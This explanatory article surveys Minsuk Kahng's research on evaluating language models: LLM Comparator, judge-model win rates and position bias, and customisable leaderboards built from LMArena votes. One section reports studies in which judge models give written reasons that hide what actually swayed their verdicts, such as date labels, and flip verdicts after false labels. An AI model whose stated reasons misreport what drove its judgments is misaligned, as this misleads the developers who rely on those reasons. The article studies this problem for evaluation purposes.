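# Minsuk Kahng's views on human-centered evaluation of AI models

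## Kahng's position and how model comparison scores are made

Minsuk Kahng is a computer scientist at Yonsei University in Seoul who builds data visualization tools for people who develop, test and choose AI models. His recent work is on evaluating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text in reply to a request (a prompt). When developers compare two models, they usually summarize the results as an aggregate score, a single number for a whole set of prompts. Kahng and his co-authors argue that this number leaves out much of what developers and users need to know about how the models differ, and that people need interactive tools to examine the data behind it.

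Kahng received his PhD from Georgia Tech in 2019. Georgia Tech's page on him lists his research theme as "Human-Centered AI through Scalable Visual Data Analytics". Visual analytics is data analysis in which people explore linked, interactive charts and tables. He taught at Oregon State University until 2022 and then joined Google's People + AI Research team. He built visual analytics tools there to help people interpret machine learning systems, according to Google Research's page on him. He moved to Yonsei in 2025.

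His interest in what a score leaves out predates chatbots. In *ActiVis*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) presented a tool of that name, which Facebook had installed on its machine learning platform. They granted that overall accuracy can be used to select a model, but found that users also wanted to know "why and when a model would perform better". ActiVis lets engineers inspect single examples and subsets that they define. The paper illustrates this with a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. A fictional user notices that the model often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description. Many of these begin with "What is", as in a question about the diameter of a golf ball, a pattern that an accuracy figure would not show. She then collects all the questions that begin that way and studies them as a group.

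The same problem has higher stakes when the subsets are groups of people. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019), which Kahng co-wrote, gives a constructed example in which a classifier is right 66.6% to 72.2% of the time for every group defined by one feature, but only 40% of the time for some groups defined by a combination of features. The paper also cites the Gender Shades study of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs, which found overall accuracy of around 90% but accuracy as low as 65% for darker-skinned women.

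### From two answers to a win rate

A classifier of that kind can be checked against a correct answer, but a language model that drafts an apology to a customer can't, because many different drafts would do. Developers therefore turned to human raters, who read two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *LLM Comparator*, a 2024 paper based on practice at Google, Kahng, Tenney and colleagues point out that this becomes too expensive when a team has to compare several to dozens of models on hundreds or thousands of prompts. Automatic side-by-side evaluation instead uses another language model, the judge model (also called an autorater or LLM-as-a-judge), to compare the answers. Google's developers used it as a first screen for newly tuned models before they paid for human ratings.

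The developer starts with a set of prompts, a test model (A) and a baseline model (B), which is often the version already in service. At Google these sets typically held a few hundred to a few thousand prompts. Some came from academic benchmarks or other teams, and others were inspired by usage logs. The prompts often have category tags such as "coding" or "email writing", so a developer can select a slice, which is a subset of the evaluation data such as all the coding prompts.

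Both models answer every prompt. The judge model then receives the prompt and the two answers, with instructions to explain which answer is better and then give a rating on a seven-point scale. The explanation is called the rationale, a word Kahng's later work also uses for a person's written reason for marking an answer wrong. Software converts the rating into a number. "A is much better" becomes 1.5 and "A is slightly better" becomes 0.5. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter paper on the same tool, gives the value for "A is better" as 1.0. Ratings in favor of B get the corresponding negative values, and zero means no preference.

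A single rating per prompt would be unreliable. Judge models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second run can produce a different verdict. They also have position bias, which means the verdict depends partly on which answer comes first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three judge models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdicts didn't match on 25.3% of the pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for the older Llama3-8B. Randomness caused an unknown share of these mismatches.

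*BayesJudge* (2026) isolates the systematic part of this error, which differs greatly between judge models. On a collection of text summaries, Claude-Haiku-4.5 produced 908 pairs of verdicts that conflicted when the order of the summaries changed. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and almost no overall preference for either position. Changing judge models may therefore also change the size of this error.

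To counter position bias, Google collected several ratings for each prompt and swapped the order of the answers in half of them. Suppose A's answer is better by *d*, and the judge model adds a bonus *b* to whichever answer comes second. A scores *d* − *b* when shown first and *d* + *b* when shown second, so the bonus cancels out and the average is *d*.

In practice the cancellation is less exact, because the scale stops at 1.5 and a strong bias can hide a small difference in quality. If a judge model always rates the second answer slightly higher, it will produce equal numbers of +0.5 and −0.5 scores, which average to zero regardless of the answers' quality. Swapping stops position bias from favouring one model, but it does not recover the verdict that a better judge model would have given.

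A prompt's score is the average of its ratings. In the longer 2024 paper, A wins the prompt if the score is above 0.25, B wins if it is below −0.25, and anything in between is a tie. For the paper's demonstration, Kahng and colleagues collected six ratings per prompt, three in each order. If four of those ratings were +0.5 and two were −0.5, for example, the average would be about 0.17 and the prompt would count as a tie, even though most of the ratings favoured A.

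Other sets of ratings, also invented, end up in the same place:

| Six ratings of one prompt | Ratings that favour A / B | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| four of +0.5, two of −0.5 | 4 / 2 | 0.17 | tie |
| two of +1.5, four of −0.5 | 2 / 4 | 0.17 | tie |
| one of +1.0, five of 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.17 | tie |
| three of +1.5, three of −1.5 | 3 / 3 | 0.00 | tie |

Only the third row looks like a tie in the ordinary sense, because the judge model mostly rated the answers as equal. In the second row, most of the ratings favour B, but two strong ratings for A outweigh them. The last row could mean that the judge model's ratings vary widely from run to run, or that it picks the answer in the same position every time. A reader might be able to work out which from the six rationales, but not from the label "tie" alone.

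The cut-off of 0.25 is a convention, and the earlier paper by Kahng and colleagues used 0.3. With six ratings, the difference has no effect, because the averages move in steps of one-twelfth and none falls between 0.25 and 0.3. A cut-off of 0.15, however, would turn the first three rows of the table into wins for A.

What remains is to count. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, under a stated rule for ties. The longer paper treats 50% as the point at which the judge model finds no difference, which fits a rule that counts each tie as half a win:

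win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ number of prompts

Suppose model A wins on 440 of 1,000 prompts, loses on 360 and ties on 200. Its win rate is 54% if each tie counts as half a win, 55% if ties are dropped, and 44% if only outright wins count. A reader who doesn't know how ties were counted can't tell whether a 44% win rate means the model won more often than it lost.

### What 54% leaves open

The 2024 paper also uses a 54% win rate as its example of the kind of result Google's engineers wanted to understand. Several quite different situations could produce that win rate.

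On a prompt set that is half coding and half email writing, model A might beat model B on 54% of the prompts in each half. It might also win 70% of the coding prompts and 38% of the email prompts, which averages to the same 54%. In the second case, a company using B for coding should probably switch to A, and a company using B for email should keep it, but neither could learn this from the overall score.

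A win rate also leaves out the size of each win or loss. If A wins 60 prompts out of 100 by 0.5 points each and loses the other 40 by 1.5, its win rate is 60% but its average score is −0.3, which puts B ahead. Developers commonly compute both, which helps them notice such a conflict but doesn't show them which prompts A lost so badly.

A lead can also be due to chance. On 300 prompts, a win rate of 54% has a 95% margin of sampling error of roughly six percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 50%. With several thousand prompts, the margin shrinks to a point or two and the lead is probably real, but the developer still does not know what caused it. Model A may have given more correct answers, or merely longer ones that the judge model rated higher, and each explanation would require different changes to the training data.

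### What Kahng does and does not claim

Kahng and colleagues accept that an aggregate score sums up performance "conveniently as a single number". They also credit judge models with speed, scale and low cost, though they note that human raters are more accurate. But they claim that neither the score nor the judge model's verdicts alone can explain why two models differ or whether the difference matters to a particular user.

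The "why" half came from conversations with more than 20 engineers and researchers at Google. Kahng presented the resulting tool, LLM Comparator, at the IEEE VIS visualization conference in October 2024. In the talk's abstract, Kahng, Tenney and colleagues (2024) described the difficulty as one of "scalability and interpretability", meaning that there are too many long answers to read and the summary figures are hard to interpret on their own.

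The half of Kahng's position about particular users comes mainly from a later paper on leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by their evaluation results. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a ranking depends on which prompts its makers included and how they combined the results, and that users inherit those choices whether or not they suit their needs. Jung and colleagues consider separate scores for coding, mathematics and other categories valuable but insufficient, because somebody still has to decide in advance what the categories are and how much each one counts. Users often discover what matters to them only after looking at some of the data. The paper therefore treats evaluation as sensemaking, the repeated work of examining data, forming an explanation and checking it against more data.

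Kahng takes a similar position in his work on system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave in an application. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) argue that fully automatic methods for improving them often miss what people intend, especially when the intention is complicated or unwritten. Their system still uses a judge model, but gives it the user's own labels to work from.

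Kahng wrote all of these papers with coauthors, so "Kahng's position" here means a view he shares with them. He is the first of ten authors on LLM Comparator. He is the corresponding author of the other two papers, which appeared at conferences in 2026 and whose first authors are his students at Yonsei.

He has stated this view most broadly on his homepage. As of December 2025, he described AI systems there as inherently imperfect and prone to unexpected failures, bias and safety problems, and wrote that such problems "are best addressed by enabling people to actively engage" with the underlying data. Calling this approach "best" is a stronger claim than saying that an average discards information, which the invented examples above are enough to establish. The stronger claim needs evidence that people who explore the discarded detail will make better decisions than people who receive a score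 and an automatic breakdown by category.

Jung and colleagues warn that users who define their own evaluation may build in narrow goals, an incomplete understanding of the task or their organisation's biases, and they do not regard the result as inherently fairer or more reliable than a fixed ranking. A team could also choose to count only the prompts on which its favourite model wins.

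## LLM Comparator: finding when, why and how two models differ

Before Kahng and colleagues built LLM Comparator, most of the Google staff they consulted loaded their evaluation results into a spreadsheet, with a prompt, two answers and a score in each row. They read rows at random, or sorted by score and read the highest and lowest. Long answers were hard to compare in spreadsheet cells, and staff had to use other tools to calculate a win rate for coding prompts alone or the average length of each model's answers. They could see that a model had won 54% of the time and could read some of its answers, but they had no easy way to relate the win rate to the answers.

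LLM Comparator shows a table of prompts and answers on the same screen as charts that summarize those rows. The table takes up just over half of the screen, and clicking on a chart filters the table. The charts cover when one model does better (on which kinds of prompt), why the judge model preferred it, and how the two models' answers differ in wording or form.

### Following a 54% win rate through the tool

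The paper's main scenario follows Alice, a fictional research engineer. Kahng and colleagues changed the details to protect confidential work but say the scenario reflects real patterns of use. Alice's team has retrained its chat model on data with more recent information, and the new model (A) has a 54% win rate against the old one (B).

Alice starts with the chart of prompt categories. It shows each category's average score and win rate with a 95% confidence interval, and highlights values that differ significantly from a draw. Model A does unusually well on fact-finding and news. Such highlights need some care, because even if two models were equally good in all of ten categories, there would be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one category passing a 95% test by luck. Alice's result is more believable than a highlight with no prior explanation, because her team had a reason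 to expect better answers about news.

Next she filters the data to news prompts and looks at the grouped rationales. The judge model most often prefers A because it "is more detailed". The second most common reason is that it "provides more up-to-date information", which the judge model gives far more often for A than for B.

The remaining charts use the text of the answers and don't depend on the judge model's reasons. One lists phrases of up to five words that one model uses much more than the other, such as "I'm sorry but", which is far more common in B's answers. Users can also write small functions, such as a search pattern that detects bulleted lists or a line of code that counts words. The tool applies these to every answer and charts the results, which is how Alice learns that A's answers are longer.

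Back in the table, Alice finds that many of B's answers are only apologies for not having current information. The new data seems to have let A answer questions that B declined. But A's answers include apologies so rarely that she begins to suspect some of them are made up, and she asks a colleague who studies that problem. LLM Comparator can't answer her question, because a phrase count doesn't show whether a news story is true, but the 54% figure alone would not have led her to ask it.

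In a second invented case, Bob's model has a win rate of 45% and does badly on poetry. He finds that it often replies with bulleted lists and explains its choice of phrases. His colleagues then tell him that the training data has very few poetry tasks and many bulleted lists, which gives the team something specific to change.

The code repository of Kahng and colleagues also includes a public example that compares two real models, Gemma 1.1 and its predecessor Gemma 1.0, both released openly by Google. The judge model rated the newer version higher in most categories, mainly because of the amount of detail. The text charts show that the newer version uses more bulleted lists and never opens an answer with "Sure", while the older version often does. A team that wants a less chatty assistant would care about that last difference whether or not it affected the score.

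### How the tool groups rationales

A thousand prompts with six ratings each produce 6,000 rationales, so the tool has to condense them. For each prompt, a language model first summarizes only the rationales on the winning side in a short bulleted list. If four ratings favor A and two favor B, the summary leaves out the rationales for B, and a user has to open the individual ratings to find them.

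The tool then sorts the bullets under labels:

1. A language model reads a sample of 200 bullets and proposes three to five labels, such as "is more concise".
2. A second model converts every bullet and label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings also reflect wording, so "provides more creative text" and "provides more detailed text" could end up close together. To reduce this effect, the tool rewrites each bullet in three ways and averages the embeddings.
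3. Software compares each bullet with each label by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. A bullet goes under every label for which the similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. It may match several labels or none.
4. The tool drops any label whose bullets largely overlap with those of another label.
5. It repeats the process on the bullets that still have no label, until there are ten labels.

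The later rounds are meant to find smaller themes, because a model given a mixed sample tends to label only the big ones. Users can delete a poor label or add a new one, and the counts update within seconds because the embeddings have already been computed.

Kahng and colleagues tested the grouping on 10 pairs of models from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared it with two standard methods: k-means, which puts each item in exactly one group, and fuzzy c-means, which gives each item a degree of membership in every group. Checking all the results by hand would have taken too long, so they used an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another. Its output matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 800 bullet-label pairs. They measured accuracy by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of matches made by both the method and the entailment model, divided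 by the number made by at least one of them.

| Method | Assignment accuracy (Jaccard overlap) | Share of bullets that fit at least one label |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Comparator | 0.630 | 43% |
| Fuzzy c-means | 0.430 | 45% |
| k-means | 0.189 | 48% |

The comparison with k-means slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because k-means puts each bullet in exactly one group, even though a bullet could belong in three or in none. Fuzzy c-means is a fairer baseline, and the gap of 0.2 is large relative to the variation between model pairs.

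Coverage is the weaker result. With any of the three methods, more than half of the bullets fit none of the ten labels. The entailment model used a strict cut-off and probably missed some valid matches, so the true coverage may be higher. Even so, the chart lists common reasons, not every reason. A reason that comes up in five of 6,000 ratings may well have no label, though it could be the one that matters most to a safety team.

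### Who used it and what they reported

Google announced the tool to selected teams in late 2023. Within five months it had more than 1,000 users, who had opened over 2,500 evaluations. Kahng and colleagues report that over 280 of them analyzed at least three evaluations and over 100 analyzed ten or more, so roughly seven in ten looked at only one or two. Many teams' evaluation software linked to LLM Comparator when a run finished, which must have brought in some curious visitors. The grouped rationales were added late in this period, so much of the early use involved the table and the simpler charts.

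The public version of Kahng and colleagues' LLM Comparator is no longer under development. Its code repository became a read-only archive on February 12, 2026, though people can still copy and run the code. By June 2026, the tool's Python library for preparing data had not moved past version 0.1, but Google's developer documentation still described and linked to the tool. The archiving applies to the public code, not to the version inside Google's own evaluation software.

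Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool to analyze evaluations that the employees had recently run. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, and the participants thought aloud. The researchers observed three ways of working with the tool.

Two participants began by reading answers. One hid the scores and tried to predict them. The other looked at the prompts where their own model had done worst, partly to check the judge model, which they knew could be wrong. This participant noticed that their model had answered a coding prompt with only code, while the baseline had added an explanation. They suspected that a particular change to the model was the cause, filtered for coding prompts and found more cases.

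Three participants already had specific undesirable model behaviors in mind. One searched for "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", which often indicate a refusal, and then checked whether the prompts were really unanswerable. Another looked for padding, such as sentences that begin with "here is".

The third approach started from the charts. One participant saw a category with an unusually high win rate, looked at a group of rationales about conciseness and wrote a word-count function, which found several irrelevant answers of one or two words. The participant who had been searching for "I'm sorry" also tried this approach. Filtering on the label "Avoids harmful content" brought up that phrase and others they had searched for by hand.

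In a later survey of 26 repeat users, 18 often read individual answers and 15 often formed hypotheses about model behavior. Of the 24 who answered the question, 20 found the tool helpful for telling two models apart with confidence. Only 12 of the 26 were satisfied with the pattern search features, and users had asked for ready-made searches for common faults such as repeated sentences.

The survey included only people who had used the tool several times in the previous two months, so it excluded anyone who had tried it once and given up. More importantly, neither study measured whether users reached correct conclusions, or whether they did better than they would have with a spreadsheet. Users' confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements, because a chart that suggests a neat but false explanation would also make people confident. A direct test would give people pairs of models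 with known differences and count how many of those differences they found with each tool.

### Whether a judge model's reasons explain its ratings

The grouped rationales explain why the judge model gave its ratings only if its written reasons reflect what determined them. Researchers can test this by adding something irrelevant to the prompt, then checking whether the rating changes and whether the rationale mentions the addition.

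Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and labeled one answer in each pair as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label. The dates never appeared in its reasons, which referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness. LLM Comparator would collect and count phrases of this sort.

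A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judge models and found exceptions. On the everyday questions, the dates appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons. This fell to 5% on creative writing, although the labels still shifted the model's choices by 29 percentage points. Labels giving the author's supposed gender barely changed any model's verdicts.

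LLM Comparator's judge model isn't shown labels like these, so the figures don't apply directly. But its reasons may be even less likely to mention the influences it is exposed to, such as length or a formal tone. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, acknowledged planted hints 59% of the time. The two models that the paper itself examined averaged about 5% at most for biases they had picked up on their own.

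The order of the steps also differs. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the verdict before the reason, which invites justification after the fact, whereas Google's judge prompt asks for the explanation first. Asking for the explanation first may not help much, however. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five small open models two summaries with false labels and then corrected the labels. The models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Telling them to reason through set criteria before deciding made almost no difference (76% to 82%). The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the models had to quote their evidence first and then score the summaries from those notes, which they could not edit. The drop is large, but the experiment covered only summaries and reported no confidence intervals.

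A convincing rationale is also weak evidence that the verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, people read rationales for verdicts known to be wrong. They inferred the wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. Someone who reads only the rationales will therefore rarely notice the judge model's mistakes, which supports the participants who insisted on reading the answers.

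So the grouped rationales are best treated as a source of hypotheses. Kahng and colleagues similarly suggest that a user who sees "is more organized" can write a function that detects bulleted lists and check whether the preferred answers contain more of them. Even a strong match would not show that the lists caused the preference, since well-organized answers may also be more accurate. To find out, someone would have to remove the bullets from the answers and run the judge model again. LLM Comparator works on finished ratings, so that experiment has to be run outside the tool.

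### Whether a person needs to do the searching

An early version of LLM Comparator used a language model for more of this work. The model described how pairs of answers differed, the user turned a description into a hypothesis, and the tool tested it by querying the model about every example. Kahng and colleagues dropped the feature because querying the model separately for each example was too slow and expensive for live feedback, and the results were unreliable on subtle questions. As a compromise, teams could run such queries in advance and load the results as an extra column, such as one showing the tone of each answer.

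*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a more recent automated system that collects two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, software groups these differences by their embeddings, and a language model condenses each group into one hypothesis about how the models differ. LLM Comparator groups rationales in a similar way, but this system starts from the answers, so it avoids the problem of a judge model giving unfaithful reasons.

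Some of the hypotheses will be false, and *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds a way to test them. A language model receives one hypothesis and one new text, but not the name of the model that wrote the text. It then scores how strongly the hypothesis suggests that a particular one of the two models wrote it. If the hypothesis is true, the scores should differ clearly between the two models' texts. The statistical test also corrects for the number of hypotheses tried, which guards against chance findings like those in the ten-category example.

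Other work tests what causes a model's behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that looks for odd behavior in a single model, then edits the prompt to find out what triggers it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The agent runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each behavior, at a total cost of $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model.

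At those prices, a hundred investigations would cost at most $200, so cost is no longer much of an argument against automation. Speed still matters when someone is waiting for the result, but not when the job runs overnight. Accuracy remains a concern, though a smaller one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they rely on the experimental measurements instead.

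This weakens the case that people must explore the data to discover how two models differ. An engineer in Alice's position could now start with a tested list of differences and spend her time deciding which matter for a news product. People also bring knowledge that isn't in the answers. The participant who noticed the bare code suspected a cause because they knew what had recently changed in their model, and an automated system would need access to the same records to make that connection.

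## Why leaderboard rankings change with the prompts that are counted

LLM Comparator is for developers who already have two models to compare. People choosing among dozens of models often start with a public leaderboard such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, and since January 2026 just Arena). A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which A's chance of beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

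P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Because each model has one score, the formula gives A the same chance of beating B on a poem as on a database query. The actual chance varies by prompt, so the published score is a kind of average that depends on which prompts visitors send. Jung and colleagues argue that this mix of prompts largely determines which model leads. Their evidence comes from 135,634 votes on 53 models, which LMArena collected between April and July 2025 and released publicly.

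### Sorting the prompts by topic

LMArena had tagged the prompts with a few broad labels, such as mathematics and creative writing. Jung and colleagues built a finer set of topics. They had GPT-5 mini write a one-sentence description of each prompt, so that prompts would be grouped by purpose and not just by wording. They converted the descriptions into embeddings and used k-means to sort them into 400 clusters. GPT-5.2 then arranged the clusters under broader headings. The researchers corrected its work by hand, moving 13% of the clusters and adding 10% of the broader categories themselves. They ended up with 8 top-level topics, 53 mid-level ones and 400 narrow ones.

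Using 400 clusters is a compromise, since narrower clusters are more specific but contain fewer votes. Even at 400, the average cluster has only about 340 votes, and each model appears in about 13 of them. At the middle level, a model appears about 100 times per topic, which is enough to spot large differences but not small ones. To check that their findings didn't depend on the number of clusters, Jung and colleagues repeated the sorting with 100 to 600 clusters. They compared which prompts fell into the topics with the most and least unusual rankings, and the results agreed for 86% of prompts.

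About 30% of prompts concern software development or AI, so the overall ranking reflects programmers' needs far more than a history teacher's. More than 1,000 prompts are bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these, compared with 72.5% for the whole dataset, although the answers often barely differed. Another 205 prompts ask how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", a popular trick question. These two groups together make up only about 1% of the votes, too few to move the overall ranking much, but the high rate for greetings suggests that some people pick a winner whether or not they see a difference.

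### Which models move

Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate within each mid-level topic, leaving out ties and adjusting for small samples. They compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Their overall ranking also uses win rates, so it can differ from LMArena's official ranking, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

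Topics such as home maintenance and applied engineering have correlations above 0.93. The lowest are 0.60 for data processing and analysis, 0.70 for web frontend (the visible part of websites) and 0.76 for simple factual queries. Some of the drop may be noise, because ranks based on fewer votes are less stable. But the top of the data processing list changes a lot. Three of the eight Claude models are in its top five, though none is in the overall top 20.

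When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini why voters preferred Claude's answers, it mostly cited correctness and precision with structured data. This explanation is weak because the model wrote it afterwards without knowing what the voters had been thinking. Still, a company that processes many spreadsheets would have reason to test those three models, which it might never have considered after reading the overall list.

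The Chinese company MiniMax's model minimax-m1 makes the largest single jump, from 19th overall to first in mathematics. It won 138 of its 168 decided votes there, or 82%. That is more than eight standard errors from its record on other topics, a gap that luck can't plausibly explain, even though some combinations will look unusual by chance among 53 topics and dozens of models.

Some of LMArena's researchers had found similar variation a year earlier by a different method. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to predict every model's Bradley–Terry score on a given prompt. On 41,507 votes not used in training, these prompt-specific scores predicted the results better than the overall ranking did, and the gain was several times the overall ranking's own gain over random guessing. Part of the improvement may come from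 predicting which prompts lead to ties, but it is hard to explain if the models rank in roughly the same order on every prompt.

Rankings also depend on where a prompt comes in a conversation. After each vote, the site brings in two new models, gives them the winning answer as context and lets the visitor continue. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds. LMArena (2025) found that counting them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

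### What a vote measures

A ranking for a user's topic helps only if the votes on that topic measure what the user cares about. Jung and colleagues tested this on mathematics, where an answer can be right or wrong, and on political disputes, where reasonable people disagree.

For the first test, GPT-5.2 selected 2,773 prompts with a definite answer from the 8,035 that LMArena had tagged as mathematics. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then separately marked each answer as right or wrong, and the researchers kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two models agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Some of their mistakes were on problems about discount rates, taxes and square roots, where a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. In another 67%, both answers were right, but voters still picked a winner 56% of the time.

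Jung and colleagues report no human check of these markings, and any errors in them would probably make the voters look worse than they were. Filtering out the 630 prompts on which the two models disagreed may have had the opposite effect, because those prompts were probably harder than average for voters too. So 74% is a rough figure, but the true one could be close to 100% only if many of the markings were wrong. The ranking of minimax-m1 is another sign of the gap between votes and correctness, since it is first in mathematics by votes but fourth by accuracy.

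If correctness doesn't fully explain the votes, style may explain some of the rest. GPT-5.2 tagged the answers for six traits, and the most common among winning answers were conciseness (50%) and elaboration (48%). These are nearly opposites, so no single style would please everyone. The researchers also found that when both answers were right and voters picked a winner, the two answers shared fewer traits than randomly paired answers did (an overlap of 0.3 against 0.5). They take this as a sign that style tipped the vote. But GPT-5.2 tagged the two answers in each pair side by side, which encourages it to point out contrasts and could by itself lower the overlap. Pairs that voters called a tie would have been a better comparison.

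For the political test, three language models labeled prompts and answers by majority vote. They identified 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes and labeled only 139 of the 2,316 answers as one-sided. This label also covered answers that evaded a historical event or distorted facts about territory. One-sided answers were most common on questions that ask for a value judgment, such as whether Israel or Palestine is right (19 of 88 prompts), and on Chinese politics and history (41 of 249).

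Three of the paper's authors, two of whom had no other part in this analysis, checked 278 of the labels. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.73 between the people's majority verdict and the models' majority verdict. It was only 0.58 among the three people, who often disagreed about what counts as one-sided.

Excluding ties, voters chose between a balanced answer and a one-sided one 81 times. They preferred the one-sided answer 54% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 65%, so voters may well have a preference that this sample is too small to detect. Reliably detecting a true 55–45 split would take almost 800 such votes.

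Jung and colleagues infer that pooled votes may favor models whose answers match the values of the largest group of voters. This is plausible, but nobody can test it with the released data, which doesn't include voters' political views. The mathematics result is stronger evidence against relying on votes, because it covers several hundred cases and the votes can be checked against correct answers.

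### Choosing and weighting slices

Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people make their own ranking from the same votes. The left side shows the topics as a tree. Users choose the slices that matter to them, exclude subtopics that don't, and give some slices more weight. They can also open example prompts to see whether a topic contains what its name suggests. The right side ranks the models on the chosen slices and shows each model's win rate in each slice as a colored cell. Clicking a cell shows the prompts used to calculate that win rate.

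Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons in coding and 40% in tutoring, while model B wins 50% and 55%. A company that does mostly coding might weight the two slices 70/30. A's score is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54.

| Weight on coding / tutoring | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 54.0 | 51.5 | A |
| 60 / 40 | 52.0 | 52.0 | neither |
| 30 / 70 | 46.0 | 53.5 | B |

A and B tie when coding has 60% of the weight, and A leads above that. A company that knows its work is at least three-quarters coding can choose A without working out the exact share, while one near 60% needs another criterion, such as price. If B had also won in coding, it would lead under any weights, and companies would not need to estimate them.

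Weighting does not reduce sampling error. If each of A's win rates came from 200 votes, its score of 54.0 would have a 95% margin of error of about five points, twice its lead over B. The interface shows error ranges when a user hovers over a cell, but someone who keeps narrowing the slices to match a very specific need will soon be comparing models on only a few votes.

The paper illustrates the interface with Priya, a fictional employee of a company that makes a tutoring app for teenagers. She removes software topics and advanced material and compares ten models that her company has tuned. One is better at mathematics and physics, and another is more consistent across subjects. A real company would first have to collect votes or other ratings for its own models, because LMArena's data covers only the 53 models it tested. The interface also uses win rates for every slice, so it carries over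 the voters' mistakes in mathematics. Jung and colleagues suggest that future versions could use correctness for mathematics and preference for other topics. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a system that partly does this by letting users set their own criteria for a good answer and filter prompts by topic.

Ten people tried the interface in 45-minute video sessions. They included AI engineers, a security consultant, a credit data analyst and a university lecturer, and they had an average of 5.5 years of experience. Each chose one of ten models for a task, such as a customer service chatbot, and explained the choice aloud.

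Several participants used the detail in ways a single ranking wouldn't have allowed. One, who believed that Claude Opus was the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they had selected. Another saw that Kimi had won 100% of its votes in a mathematics education topic, but ignored this because there were so few. A third opened a broad topic that had looked relevant and found that some of its subtopics had nothing to do with their work.

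One participant, who was choosing a model for mathematics education, noticed that minimax did badly at comparing decimals, but decided that students could manage this by themselves and "weighted it lower in my head". That may be sound professional judgment, or it may be a way of excusing a model they already liked. The researchers warn that users may choose narrow or biased weights, but their study can't show whether this participant did, because it had no measure of a good choice and no comparison group using the ordinary leaderboard. A larger study could ask people to pick a model with each kind of leaderboard, then have them judge the chosen models blind on prompts from their own work.

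### What Arena has changed

Arena ranked models separately on topics such as coding and mathematics before Jung and colleagues published their paper, and it has since added many more rankings. In November 2025 it introduced eight occupational rankings, including law and medicine, and an Expert ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026 it grouped more than 250,000 web development prompts into categories, saying that a single global leaderboard had become "less sufficient". By August it had also split its ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, into code, chat and work.

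These rankings largely address the complaint that an overall score hides differences between topics, though Arena still decides what the topics are. Narrower topics are harder to rank because they get fewer votes. Frick and colleagues point out that only 0.6% of prompts involve SQL, a language for querying databases, and that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. At that rate, collecting enough SQL votes would take around a million votes in total. Their prediction model learns from votes on other prompts, so it can produce a fairly stable ranking from 100 to 250 prompts. A company could use it to rank models on prompts from its own customers.

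The predictions are good enough to be useful. In January 2025 Frick and colleagues entered a system on the leaderboard that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. It took first place with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single model, so it would be expected to win about 54% of decided votes against that model. But the method predicts votes, so it also learns the voters' errors. It also doesn't need the models to answer the new prompts, so there may be no answers for a user to read. Jung and colleagues' participants relied on reading answers to understand the scores.

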